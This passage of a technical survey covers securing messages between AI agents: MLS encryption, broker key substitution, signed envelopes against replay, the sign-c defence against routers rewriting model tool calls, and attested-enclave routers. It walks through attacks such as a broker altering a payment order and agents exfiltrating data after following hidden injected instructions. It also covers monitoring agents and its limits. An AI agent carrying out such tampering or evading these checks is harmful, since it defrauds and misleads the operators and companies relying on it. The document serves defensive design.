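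A broker can also undo a removal by withholding messages. Suppose it never gives the payment agent the commit that removed the stock agent, or anything sent after it. The payment agent then continues to encrypt under the old epoch's secret, which the stock agent still has. The attacker in the stock agent can read those messages if it works with the broker. To detect the split, members have to use a channel that the broker does not control to compare a short value that MLS derives for each epoch.

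The protection against repeated messages also has a gap, because a sender's signature does not cover the message number. Another group member can take a signed payment order and encrypt it again as if it were new. Beurdouche and colleagues advise putting a unique identifier inside the signed content. For payments, this can be the invoice number.

A broker can store ciphertext for years and decrypt it later if the encryption becomes breakable. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of attackers who record traffic now and decrypt it once they have a powerful enough quantum computer. All the cipher suites in the original MLS standard agree on keys with elliptic curves, which such a computer could break. As a defence, a group can mix into its keys a secret that its members obtained in some other way. SLIM's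 draft allows routing nodes to negotiate quantum-resistant keys for the links between them, but this does not strengthen the MLS encryption of the content.

### When the broker supplies the keys

All of this assumes the keys are genuine, but agents often get each other's keys from the broker. A dishonest broker can exploit this before the agents exchange any messages.

1. The purchasing agent asks the broker for the payment agent's key package.
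2. The broker returns a package that it made itself, with the payment agent's name and the broker's own keys.
3. The purchasing agent creates a group with what it takes to be the payment agent and sends the order.
4. The broker decrypts the order, changes 400 euros to 4,000, and sends it to the real payment agent through another group, in which it poses as the purchasing agent.

Both agents see a valid encrypted session. The result is the same as with two TLS connections and an intermediary between them.

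Beurdouche and colleagues write that even a malicious delivery service cannot add itself to a group. This holds only if the agents verify credentials through something the broker does not control. MLS permits a "basic" credential, which only states a name, so anyone can create one. If the agents require certificates instead, the attack fails at step 3 because the broker has no certificate for the payment agent's name.

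The simplest defense is pinning, in which the purchasing agent stores the payment agent's key and refuses any other. A company that runs both agents can install the keys before the agents first start. Agents from different companies often have to accept the first key they receive. This practice, called trust on first use, gives no protection if the broker substitutes its own key at that moment. Pinning also makes ordinary key changes look like attacks. If an agent gets new keys every hour, the company would do better to pin the authority that certifies the agent.

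With an independent identity service, the broker no longer vouches for agents' keys. Budzyn and colleagues propose combining short-lived certificates, which a workload identity system issues and renews automatically, with decentralized identifiers on a ledger that approved parties maintain. If the company revokes an agent's identity, the system stops renewing its certificate. The identity service then becomes the most valuable target. Barnes and colleagues consider a compromise of this service much more serious than one of the delivery service, because the attacker can impersonate any agent. Keeping it independent of the broker still helps, since an attacker with false credentials also needs a way to reach the messages or join the group.

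Key transparency makes such forgeries visible. The identity service publishes all keys in a log that it can add to but cannot rewrite without detection. An IETF draft combines two hash trees, a prefix tree for looking up a name and a log tree for recording successive versions. The purchasing agent checks that the key it received is in the log. The payment agent's operator regularly searches the log for keys under the agent's name that the operator did not create.

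The log gives the operator evidence of a false key, but possibly too late. If the key is valid for ten minutes and the operator checks the log once a day, the attacker has time to redirect a payment. The log also helps only if somebody checks it and everyone sees the same version. A dishonest service could show the false key to the purchasing agent and a log that omits it to the payment agent's operator, so the parties or an outside auditor need to compare what they have received.

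### Why operators want to read the traffic

Many companies want a broker that can read messages. They use gateways to block forbidden commands, stop confidential data from leaving, and keep a record for auditors. End-to-end encryption prevents the gateway from doing any of this.

The objection is stronger for agents than for people. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction in a web page may send a customer list to an outsider, and if it encrypts the list first, a gateway cannot distinguish the message from ordinary encrypted traffic. A company that encrypts all messages without monitoring any is protected against its broker but still exposed to its own agents. Budzyn and colleagues note that an attacker can fully control an agent while the usual measures of system health stay normal, and that one agent's mistake can spread to others with more privileges. They therefore want operators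 to monitor the messages between agents.

Companies faced the same choice with employees' web traffic. Many installed a proxy that terminated TLS and inspected the content, and they added the proxy's certificate authority to every employee's computer to avoid warnings. In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017) found signs of such interception, including by antivirus programs, in 4% to 11% of connections to three large services. Depending on the service, interception made 32% to 97% of the affected connections less secure, mostly because the intercepting software used weaker encryption than the browser.

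The figures describe the products of that time, and a modern gateway may handle TLS well. But a machine installed for security can still become the weakest point on the path. The attacks on LiteLLM followed the same pattern, because a gateway that could read everything was an attractive target for theft.

Other researchers tried to give middleboxes only limited access. *Multi-Context TLS (mcTLS)* (Naylor, Schomp and colleagues, 2015) let the two ends name each middlebox and decide which parts of the traffic it could read or change. *BlindBox* (Sherry, Lan and colleagues, 2015) searched encrypted traffic for suspicious strings without decrypting it, but took so long to set up a connection that it suited only long-lived ones. A search for known strings would also miss a forged payment order worded like a genuine one.

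### Checks that leave the broker blind

A company can move the inspection to the endpoints, where the plaintext exists anyway. Each agent's software applies the rules before it encrypts a message, and sends a copy to an audit store. The policy gate that Liu and colleagues tested ran on the client side, so this kind of check does not need a gateway.

However, a compromised agent may skip the check or leave things out of its log. The company can reduce this risk by recording the agent's activity from outside its program. Budzyn and colleagues describe AgentSight, a tool that runs in the Linux kernel. It captures an agent's encrypted exchanges with its model, extracts their meaning, and links them to the files and processes the agent touches. An attacker would have to take over the operating system to escape it. Comparing the sender's log with the receiver's also exposes omissions, unless both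 agents are compromised. But the company has to control the machines, and it doesn't control those of a supplier whose agent is on the other end. The audit store is also a new collection of plaintext that needs protection.

With MLS, the company can instead add an auditor to the group as an ordinary member. The auditor decrypts everything, and the other agents know it is there because nobody can join an MLS group without the other members finding out. This matters most between companies, where a supplier can decide whether to exchange messages with the auditor present.

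An auditor is less dangerous than a gateway because it can't alter messages in transit or sign as another agent. But whoever breaks into it can read the whole group's traffic for as long as it remains a member. MLS has no read-only membership, so the agents' software must reject any orders or membership changes from the auditor. An auditor that receives messages at the same time as everyone else can report a bad payment order but can't stop it. Preventing the payment would require the payment agent to wait for the auditor's approval, which would add a delay and let the auditor block payments.

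If a gateway needs only a few facts, the sender can disclose just those. MLS messages have an authenticated but unencrypted field, which servers can read and group members can check for changes. A JWE header can do the same. The purchasing agent might write "payment, under 1,000 euros" in this field and encrypt the invoice number, the supplier and the exact amount. The gateway can then enforce a spending limit without learning whom the company pays.

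However, the sender can lie in the readable field. An order labeled "under 1,000 euros" could contain a payment of 4,000, so the payment agent has to compare the label with the content and reject a mismatch. If both agents are compromised, the gateway will accept whatever they write. Budzyn and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The purchasing agent could prove that the sealed amount is below the limit. This requires extra computation and works only for rules that can be expressed mathematically, so it can't prove that an instruction is not an attempt to manipulate the payment agent.

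Whether to encrypt messages from agent to agent or let the broker inspect them depends largely on who runs the broker. If a company runs the broker and all the agents itself, a gateway that reads the traffic may be a reasonable choice, because the same administrators could read the messages on the agents' machines anyway. Encryption would then mainly limit the damage from a break-in at the gateway. If an outside firm runs the broker, or the agents belong to several companies, the case for encrypting messages end to end is much stronger, and checks at the endpoints or a declared auditor can do most of what the gateway did. A company that still wants its gateway to read all messages does not have to let the gateway change them.

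## Signatures on content the intermediary may read

The purchasing agent can leave "pay invoice 17, 400 euros" readable and add a signature. A gateway can read the order, check it against a spending limit and pass it on. If the gateway changes any part of the order, such as raising the amount to 4,000 euros, the signature no longer matches and the company can detect the change.

If the purchasing agent signed only the text of the order, the signature would still be valid if the gateway delivered the order twice, a month late or to the wrong agent. The purchasing agent therefore also has to sign a few facts about the message.

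### An envelope for invoice 17

A signed envelope for this order could have the following fields.

| Field | Value in the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Purchasing agent, key 3 | Another agent's order passing as the purchasing agent's |
| Receiver | Payment agent | Redirection to a different agent |
| Task identifier | Supplier bills, November 2026 | Reuse of the message in another task |
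| Sequence number | 42 | Replay and reordering |
| Expiry | 7 December 2026, 15:05 UTC | Delivery after the order has gone stale |
| Body hash | SHA-256 hash of the order | Changes to the order |
| Signature | Computed over all the fields above | Changes to any field |

The receiver field matters most when several agents could act on the same message. Suppose the company has two payment agents, one for each subsidiary. Without a named receiver, the gateway could deliver the order to both. Number 42 would be new to each agent, so both would pay. LibreFang's *OFP Wire Encryption*, which documents an open-source protocol for linking agent systems, describes the same problem with a captured handshake. The protocol now includes the sender's and recipient's names in the authenticated data.

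The task identifier protects short replies. Without it, an orchestrator could take the purchasing agent's signed "yes, go ahead" for a 40-euro order and attach it to a 4,000-euro order in another task.

When the envelope arrives, the payment agent makes these checks.

1. It looks up the purchasing agent's public key in its own settings and verifies the signature.
2. It hashes the body and compares the result with the body hash.
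3. It confirms that it is the named receiver and that the order has not expired.
4. It confirms that it has not already accepted number 42 from this sender.
5. It records the number and pays.

The payment agent has to check the signature before it records the message number. Otherwise, an attacker could send a forged message numbered 43, and the agent would later reject the genuine one as a repeat. LibreFang's protocol uses this order for its handshakes.

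Developers can easily include the right fields in a message but forget to sign some of them. Velida's *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents* gives sample code for an envelope with a recipient, a timestamp and a nonce, a random value the sender uses only once. The signature covers only the hashes of the payload and the conversation so far, so an intermediary could put a new nonce and the current time on an old message, and the code would accept it again. The code also stores a fingerprint of each message, but it never checks new messages against the stored fingerprints, which could catch the repeat.

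### Recognizing a repeated message

The payment agent can detect repeats with very little memory by storing only the highest number it has accepted from each sender and rejecting any message numbered at or below it. This also enforces the order of messages. However, the agent will reject a legitimate message that arrives after a higher-numbered one from the same sender. Some brokers deliver messages out of order, or more than once, even in normal operation. Standard queues in Amazon SQS, a widely used message queue, can do both.

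A more tolerant method is to remember every nonce until its message expires. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking what agents may do, accepts messages for 300 seconds by default and keeps the nonces it has seen in a shared store. At 10,000 messages an hour, that store would hold only about 830 nonces at a time. A receiver that also needs messages in the right order can hold message 43 until message 42 arrives.

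A short expiry time keeps the list small and limits how late the gateway can deliver an order, but it would also make the payment agent reject every order that had waited in the queue during an hour's outage.

The record of accepted messages also has to survive a restart. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a test in which a checker rejected all 452 single-use permission tokens when they were presented again immediately after their first use. But the test ran within one process, so it doesn't show what happens when a checker restarts and loses its memory. An order could also be accepted twice if the company runs two copies of the payment agent to share the load, because each copy could accept it once. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a protocol for signed messages between agents, therefore requires all copies that answer under one name to share a single record.

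An honest retry can duplicate an order. If the purchasing agent gets no reply and resends its order with a new nonce, the second copy passes every check in the envelope. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for connecting agents, therefore separates the nonce from an idempotency key, which identifies the operation. On a retry, the sender normally generates a new nonce but reuses the idempotency key, and the receiver uses that key to avoid carrying out the operation twice. For payments, the key can again be the invoice number.

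### Noticing a withheld message

A signature cannot force an intermediary to deliver a message, so the agents can only detect that a message is missing. As in MLS, a gap in the sequence numbers reveals a loss, unless the missing message was the last one.

The purchasing agent can handle that case by waiting for the payment agent's signed acknowledgement of message 42. If no acknowledgement arrives within, say, ten minutes, the purchasing agent raises an alarm or tries again.

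A sender that gets no acknowledgement cannot tell whether the broker withheld the order, the broker delivered it but withheld the reply, or the payment agent crashed or is just slow. LLM agents can take from seconds to hours to finish a task, so a short timeout will cause many false alarms, and a long one gives a dishonest broker plenty of time to withhold an order unnoticed. If the payment agent sends an interim acknowledgement when it receives the order, the sender can set a short timeout for delivery and a longer one for the work.

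The receiver can also expect regular messages. If the purchasing agent sends a signed note every five minutes with the number of its latest message, the broker cannot hide message 42 without also withholding the next note. The payment agent then notices the missing note within minutes, although it still has to contact the purchasing agent some other way to learn the cause.

### The same order in different bytes

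An honest intermediary can break a signature by accident. Most agent protocols use JSON, a text format, and a program that relays JSON often reads a message into memory and writes it out again. The order `{"invoice": 17, "amount": 400}` may then come out as `{"amount":400,"invoice":17}`. Both texts mean the same thing, but their bytes differ, so their hashes differ too, and the payment agent would reject a valid order. Budzyn and colleagues warn that such changes break the chain of trust when messages pass through several agents. If this happens often, operators will be tempted to turn off signature checking.

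Canonicalization solves this by rewriting the data into one fixed byte form before hashing. Ghosh uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, an internet specification that sorts the field names and allows only one way to write each number and character. The purchasing agent and the payment agent both apply it, so their hashes match even if the gateway reformats the text in between. Budzyn and colleagues prefer to replace JSON with CBOR, a compact binary format, using a fixed encoding and a signed envelope called COSE. A third option is to put the signed order inside the message as one encoded string, which relays normally copy unchanged. The gateway can still decode and read it.

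Canonicalization adds a risk because two programs may interpret the same text differently. If an order contains the amount twice, first as 400 and then as 4,000, one JSON reader may keep the first value and another the last. The software that checks the signature could then approve 400 euros while the software that pays sends 4,000. Ghosh found similar disagreements while building PCM. One JSON reader takes 1e400 as infinity, while another reports an error. A browser and a general-purpose address parser find different hosts in the address `http://a.example\@b.example/`.

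PCM therefore rejects duplicate field names and numbers too large to represent, among other things. The payment agent can also protect itself by acting only on the data its signature check parsed, instead of parsing the original text again.

### How sign-c protects a model's response

The same problem is harder on the path to a model, because routers often reformat responses, and a tool call in a response may run immediately. Luo and colleagues designed sign-c to stop their own attack, in which a router rewrites a tool call after the model produces it. Sign-c uses two programs, a shim that runs beside the agent and a gateway that runs between the router and the model.

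1. The shim signs a canonical form of the agent's request and sends it to the router.
2. The router reads the fields it needs, such as the model's name, and forwards the request. The gateway verifies the signature and passes the request to the model.
3. The gateway reduces the model's response to its execution-bearing fields: the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the reason the model stopped.
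4. It signs a short record of the exchange and returns the record with the response.
5. The shim computes the same record from what it received. It passes the response to the agent only if the two match and the signature is valid.

Luo and colleagues write the record as

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here, s is the session, t the turn within it, q the request and c the execution-bearing part of the response. The function κ puts data into canonical form, and H is a hash. The session and turn prevent the router from replaying an old response. The hash of the request prevents it from attaching a genuine response to a different request.

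A router might remove the signature and make it look as if the provider never signs. The shim therefore needs the provider's key and signing policy in advance. It can fetch them directly from the provider's web domain, or the user can install them with the shim. With these pinned, the shim treats a missing signature as a failure. Protocols with optional signatures lack this check. The router can still refuse to forward the response, but the shim will detect that nothing arrived.

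Pinning fails if the router's operator also supplies the shim, because the operator could install a false key. A user who downloads a ready-made client from a cheap reseller would gain nothing from sign-c.

### What the tests of sign-c established

Luo and colleagues replayed the altered responses from their coding experiments, 353 from APPS programming problems and 58 from Django repairs, and the shim rejected them all. In a separate test on AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, the router's attacks succeeded in 74.6% of cases without a defense and in none with sign-c. Four defenses that ran only on the agent's side left the success rate between 45.6% and 52.9%.

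A working signature scheme should get this perfect score. The shim's check doesn't depend on whether a tool call looks suspicious, so it catches plausible forgeries as easily as clumsy ones. But the replayed attacks were not designed against sign-c. An attacker who knew about it would probably look for differences in how the shim and the agent interpret a tool call, or target text the signature doesn't cover.

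The shim also raised no false alarms on 694 genuine AgentDojo responses, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. More importantly, the result covers only reordered fields and changed whitespace. Luo and colleagues did not test responses that a router reassembles from a stream or translates from one provider's format into another's, and translation is a large part of what many routers do. A router that gives each tool call a new identifier during translation would break the signature, because the identifier is one of the signed fields.

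They also varied how much of the response the gateway signed, using 439 pairs of original and altered solutions. When the signature also covered the model's explanatory text, the shim rejected every reformatted response. When it covered the raw bytes, the shim rejected responses with even one reordered field. When it left out the execution-bearing fields, the shim caught no attacks.

The median added delay was 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds that the model typically took to answer. The percentage is small mainly because the model is slow. For a broker that delivers a message in ten milliseconds, three more would be noticeable. The signature itself took only 57 microseconds, so software built for a broker could probably add less delay.

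Signing only tool calls leaves some content open to change. A router can still rewrite the model's explanation, which may mislead a person or another agent that reads it. It can also inflate the token count it bills for, since sign-c doesn't sign usage figures. If an agent runs code that the model wrote as ordinary text, developers have to extend the canonical form to include that text.

### Lessons from email and web requests

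Luo and colleagues took the idea of signing selected parts of a message from DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a 2011 standard for email. The sending domain signs chosen header fields and a hash of the body, and the receiving server looks up the public key in the domain name system. Mail servers along the way can read everything and add headers. One of DKIM's canonical forms tolerates changes in whitespace, but a mailing list that adds a footer still breaks the signature.

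Long use of DKIM has exposed two weaknesses that an agent protocol should avoid. A DKIM signature does not cover the address where mail servers actually deliver a message, so spammers can obtain one signed message from a reputable service and resend it to millions of people with the signature intact. The receiver field prevents this redirection attack. DKIM also gives a receiver no way to know that a message should have been signed. Domain owners have to publish a separate policy, called DMARC, that tells receivers what to do with mail that fails authentication. DMARC serves much the same purpose as the pinned policy in sign-c.

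HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 standard, lets a program sign chosen parts of a web request, such as its address and headers. It can also cover the body through a hash of its bytes, but the hash no longer matches if a router rewrites the JSON, so the standard suits intermediaries that leave the body unchanged. Ghosh notes that the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) uses the standard for requests, along with a time limit and a list of used nonces. ANP's designers warn that identifying the sender of a request does not prove that the sender was authorized to make it.

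### Official guidance and the keys it depends on

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, issued its first list for agentic applications in December 2025. The list names "insecure inter-agent communication" (ASI07) as one of the ten main risks and describes spoofed messages that misdirected entire clusters of agents (OWASP, 2025). According to Velida, who quotes the guidelines, developers should sign messages, hash both the payload and its context, and protect exchanges with nonces, session identifiers and timestamps.

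Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives more concrete advice in *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages*. Because TLS stops protecting a message once it lands in a queue, AWS recommends that the sender sign the message through AWS's Key Management Service and attach the signature as a message attribute. The receiver should verify the signature before acting. AWS considers TLS with authentication usually sufficient for agents that connect directly within one trust zone, a group of agents with similar roles and risks. AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* places message signing at the third of five maturity levels for multi-agent systems.

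This advice has two gaps. It covers the integrity of a message but doesn't mention sequence numbers or expiry times, so a company that followed it exactly could still pay an invoice twice. It also recommends separate signing keys for each trust zone and claims that agents cannot forge each other's messages. If all the agents in a zone can sign with the same key, a valid signature identifies the zone but not the agent. Proving which agent wrote an order requires a separate key for each agent.

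According to its documentation, LibreFang derives the key that authenticates individual messages from plaintext nonces and a secret that all peers share. Anyone who knows the secret and has observed the handshake can compute the key and forge messages in that connection. The maintainers list this as an open problem.

The model should never see the keys, wherever they are stored. An LLM can repeat anything in its context, so a key in a prompt or a readable configuration file may end up in a message or a log. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* recommends storing credentials in a dedicated key vault. Ghosh goes further and gives all signing to a separate service, which signs a message only if the named sender is the agent that submitted it. The service also sets the timestamp and nonce, so a compromised agent cannot backdate a message.

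This prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. An agent that has followed a hidden instruction can still ask for a signature on a harmful order, and the signature will be valid.

Companies also need to replace keys from time to time. The sender field in the example names "key 3" so that the payment agent can accept both keys 3 and 4 during a changeover. The company should keep the old public key, because an auditor may need it to check last year's orders. AWS recommends automatic rotation, but KMS has traditionally offered it only for symmetric encryption keys, not for the asymmetric keys that signing requires, so a company should confirm that it works for signing keys before relying on it.

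Revocation is more urgent, because a thief can sign new orders with a stolen key until every receiver stops accepting it. A dishonest broker can withhold any revocation notice sent through it, so receivers should fetch the list of revoked keys from another source or rely on short-lived certificates. Budzyn and colleagues warn that their design, which records revocations on a blockchain, leaves a short interval in which a revoked agent may still connect.

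If each agent in a chain adds a signature, the envelope grows with the length of the chain. Ten common elliptic-curve signatures take up 640 bytes. Budzyn and colleagues' figures imply that ten signatures made with ML-DSA, a newer scheme designed to resist quantum computers, take up between about 24,000 and 46,000 bytes, far more than the order itself.

### Who has to take part

Only the sending and receiving agents need new software, provided the broker delivers the envelope intact. A company that runs both agents can start signing on its own. If different companies run them, they have to agree on the fields and the canonical form, and exchange keys through a channel the broker doesn't control. They also have to define an extension for the signature if they use A2A.

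The model's provider has to sign its responses. Luo and colleagues ran the gateway themselves and no provider took part, so their tests show only that the method works technically. They propose that providers send the signature in a single response header, which existing clients could ignore, and publish the key on their own domains. One provider could adopt this without waiting for others, and its customers would benefit immediately.

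Major providers do not appear to sign their models' outputs yet. In March, the blogger meawoppl (2026) wrote in *sign your outputs* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could do so with existing technology but had not. In August, *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) still described responses from model providers as carrying no verifiable statement of what produced them. It proposes a standard signature that binds a response to a provider and a named model, but it is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted.

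Customers and developers have shown some interest in signed responses. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Feature Request*, asks OpenAI and Anthropic to sign every reply so that relays cannot alter it. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding signed statements to existing model interfaces in a way that works across several intermediaries. The software library *llm_sign* verifies signed responses from services that offer them. It also has a mode that accepts unsigned responses. In that mode, a router can strip a signature unnoticed unless the client keeps its own record of which services should sign.

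If providers signed their responses, resellers that charge for an expensive model but secretly use another company's cheaper one would lose business, because they could not produce the expected signature. Honest routers would have to adapt too. Many switch to a second provider when the first is unavailable, and the shim would reject its response unless the user had also pinned that provider's key. The customer's check would not detect a provider that substituted a cheaper model itself, because the provider could sign the response under the expensive model's name.

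## Attested enclaves and several independent routes

Signed responses would stop a router from altering tool calls, but model providers do not yet sign them. Two designs protect messages without requiring the far end to sign or decrypt anything new. AEGIS (Xie et al., June 2026) has the router handle plaintext inside hardware that its operator cannot inspect. MIRROR (Lun et al., October 2026) sends a message through several intermediaries and accepts the version that most of them report.

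### How AEGIS proves what the router runs

An enclave is a part of a computer where programs run in memory that even the operating system cannot read or change. In AEGIS, only the part of the router that processes messages runs in the enclave. The user's agent connects to the enclave over TLS, and the enclave opens a second TLS connection to the model provider. The rest of the machine, called the host, carries the encrypted traffic for both connections but doesn't have the keys. The provider receives an ordinary request and doesn't have to change anything.

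Users cannot inspect the operator's machine, so they need evidence that an enclave exists and runs the right program. They prepare once per software release.

1. The operator publishes the source code with a recipe that always produces the same program, byte for byte. It signs a record of the release and enters it in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
2. The user, or the user's coding agent, reads the code, builds the program and computes its measurement, a hash of the complete program image. A small program on the user's machine, the sidecar, stores this value.

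At the start of each session, the sidecar then checks the enclave.

3. The sidecar connects to the router and sends a nonce.
4. The enclave requests an attestation from the hardware platform. This signed statement contains the measurement of the running program, the nonce and a hash of the enclave's TLS certificate.
5. The sidecar checks that the signature leads back to the platform's vendor, that debugging is off, and that the measurement is the stored one. It also checks that the nonce is the one it just sent and that the certificate belongs to the connection it is using.
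6. If every check succeeds, the sidecar sends the prompt. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The certificate check stops the operator from passing off another program as a genuine enclave. The operator could run a program that reads everything it receives alongside the enclave. When the sidecar connects, the program could pass the nonce to the enclave and return a genuine, fresh attestation. Without the check, the sidecar would then send its prompt to the program. The check detects the substitution because the attestation names the enclave's certificate, and the program lacks the private key to use that certificate.

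*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) argues that a valid TLS identity and a valid attestation are not enough if they authenticate different endpoints, and that attackers who steal reusable credentials can still get around some designs that combine the two. AEGIS ties its attestation to a certificate that can serve more than one connection, so an attacker who stole the certificate's private key could probably repeat the attack until the enclave changed certificates. The paper's system, TLSLatch, ties the attestation to a single connection.

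Unlike earlier attested gateways, AEGIS also has the client verify the gateway before sending the prompt. If the client checks only afterward, a false gateway has already read the prompt. A signature at the end of a streamed response would also come too late, because a coding agent may run the first tool call before the rest arrives. In AEGIS, every piece of the response travels through the connection that the sidecar has already verified.

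### What stays on the host

The host still does all the work that doesn't require reading messages, including authenticating customers and billing. It communicates with the enclave through two calls with 18 fields in total, none of which can hold a network address or any text from a message.

| Item | Enclave | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, responses and tool calls | Holds the plaintext | Carries ciphertext |
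| Customer's key for the router | Removes it before forwarding | Checks it |
| Provider's key | Adds it to the request | Stores it |
| Destination | Has a fixed list of addresses | Chooses an entry by name |
| Token counts, status and delay | Reports them | Uses them for billing |

The list of destinations is part of the measured program, so the host cannot add an address. With three valid entries in the prototype's list, the host's choice conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per request.

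The enclave copies requests and responses without changing them, so customers must write their requests in each provider's own format. Many routers translate between formats. If the enclave did this, the attestation would prove only that the translating program ran, and the user would also have to trust the translation.

Exact copying also limits the host's ability to substitute a different model. In a test, the host's records named a different model from the one in the user's request, but the enclave still forwarded the request as written. The host could still overstate the number of tokens on the bill, because it keeps the accounts.

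### How far the evidence for AEGIS goes

Xie and colleagues tried the four router attacks that Liu and colleagues had described. All four succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS, as expected if the host has no plaintext to read or rewrite. Their attempts to get around the boundary were more useful tests. They had the host specify an unknown destination, and they presented a different certificate after the sidecar had finished its checks. AEGIS refused to proceed in both cases. They also captured the host's network traffic during a live response and found only ciphertext.

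They then checked the protocol with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. In the model, the host controls every channel and can get valid attestations for any program except the approved one. ProVerif proved five properties, including that the sidecar never releases a prompt before verification and that the host never obtains the prompt's content. When they removed any one of six checks from the model, at least one proof failed, so all six are needed.

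The model assumes perfect cryptography, a perfect enclave and code that copies every byte correctly. It doesn't represent message length or timing. The proofs therefore support the design, but confidence in the actual program depends on people reading its code.

That program has 851 lines in five files. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. To test whether users could audit it, the researchers planted ten faults and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither reported a fault in the clean version. Ten faults are a small sample, and a hostile operator would try harder to hide a backdoor. The 851 lines exclude the enclave toolkit, the base system and the compiler, which every user of AEGIS has to trust or audit separately.

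AEGIS added little delay for a router, with a median of 5.7 milliseconds for a small request. The same relay running as an ordinary program added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave and its checks account for 2.0 milliseconds. Opening a verified session took another 12 milliseconds. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request. In tests with real providers, whose median response times were around a second, all 300 requests succeeded.

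A busy message broker might lose more performance. In *An Analysis of AWS Nitro Enclaves for Database Workloads*, Lutsch, Franck and colleagues (2025) tested a fast database in the type of enclave that AEGIS uses. The database ran at full speed when its clients were also inside the enclave. With the clients outside, throughput fell by up to 92.5% and delays grew up to twentyfold, because all traffic had to pass through one local socket and the programs that connect it to the network.

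### What AEGIS reveals and assumes

The host still sees the size and timing of every encrypted record, which provider and account serve the request, whether it succeeded, and how many tokens it used. Because a model streams its answer in small pieces, the size of each encrypted piece reveals the approximate length of its text. Earlier researchers reconstructed parts of chatbot answers from such lengths. Xie and colleagues point out that a router's operator is especially well placed to do this, since it sees all the traffic and can send its own prompts to collect training examples. AEGIS does not pad its messages. Padding inside the enclave would be a good remedy because the host could not turn it off, but it would add to the code that users have to audit.

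The operator can also shut down the enclave or drop traffic. It cannot pass off a shortened response as complete, because the enclave sends the end marker only after the provider has sent one.

AEGIS assumes that the model provider is honest, that no certificate authority issues a false certificate in the provider's name, and that the enclave hardware works as its maker describes. Of the three, the hardware assumption has held up least well in practice.

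### Attacks on the enclaves themselves

The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which protect a user from the company that rents the machine from Amazon, but not from Amazon itself. Lutsch and colleagues explain that Amazon controls the hypervisor, the software that separates the enclave from the host. Nitro Enclaves also do not encrypt memory by themselves, so Amazon could in principle copy an enclave's memory. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) also treats the hypervisor as trusted. It adds that an enclave may share a processor cache with the host, which might let an attacker infer some of the enclave's data, although the practicality of such an attack is debated.

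AEGIS as built therefore replaces trust in a router's operator with trust in Amazon. That is a large improvement for a developer who now sends prompts through an unknown reseller, but a company that wants to hide its messages from Amazon needs different hardware.

Intel and AMD sell processors with encrypted memory that are meant to keep even the cloud company from reading the data. Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access can defeat this protection. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

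The attack works because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers collected the ciphertexts of known values and looked for them while an Intel processor was signing. From a single signature, they recovered a key used to certify attestations, on a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. With this key, they could sign a false attestation for any program. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU programs without protection, and they extracted signing keys from protected programs on recent AMD processors.

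If a router like AEGIS ran on an Intel machine that its operator owned, the operator could use this attack to forge an attestation with the expected measurement, nonce and certificate. Every check in the sidecar would succeed, and the operator would read the prompts.

Intel and AMD promise no fix for such physical attacks, which both say their technology is not meant to stop (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025; AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel advises users to find out how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. According to Chuang and colleagues, some services have begun to check that a machine is in a known data center, or to accept only listed processors. These measures help, but users then have to trust whoever physically secures the data center.

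Some attacks need no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone. Their attacker controls the host's software and firmware, as a server's owner does. AMD derives a different attestation key for each firmware version from a secret seed in the chip, so that old, vulnerable firmware cannot be passed off as an updated version. Shen and Qin used a flaw in the chip's start-up code to run their own program on its security processor. They then extracted the seed, from which an attacker can compute the key for any past or future version.

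AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That answer is weak because the start-up code is permanent and an attacker with the seed can claim to have any update installed. Clients are safest rejecting all attestations from Milan processors. Other recent attacks on AMD's technology are easier to handle because AMD has issued updates, and a client can require an attestation from a patched version.

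Enclaves can also fail through ordinary programming mistakes. Trail of Bits, a security company, spent 12 weeks reviewing the enclave system that WhatsApp uses to run AI on private messages. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after the hardware took the measurement, so a change to those files would not have shown up in the attestation. The company's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) also lists attestations with no guarantee of freshness, which the nonce in AEGIS is meant to provide. Meta has far more security staff than a typical router operator, so smaller operators probably make similar mistakes.

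### The cost of running the model in an enclave

The relay in AEGIS needs no GPU, and the model provider still receives the prompt in plaintext. A provider could run the model in an enclave that includes the GPU. The relay could then require an attestation from the provider too, which Xie and colleagues leave for later work.

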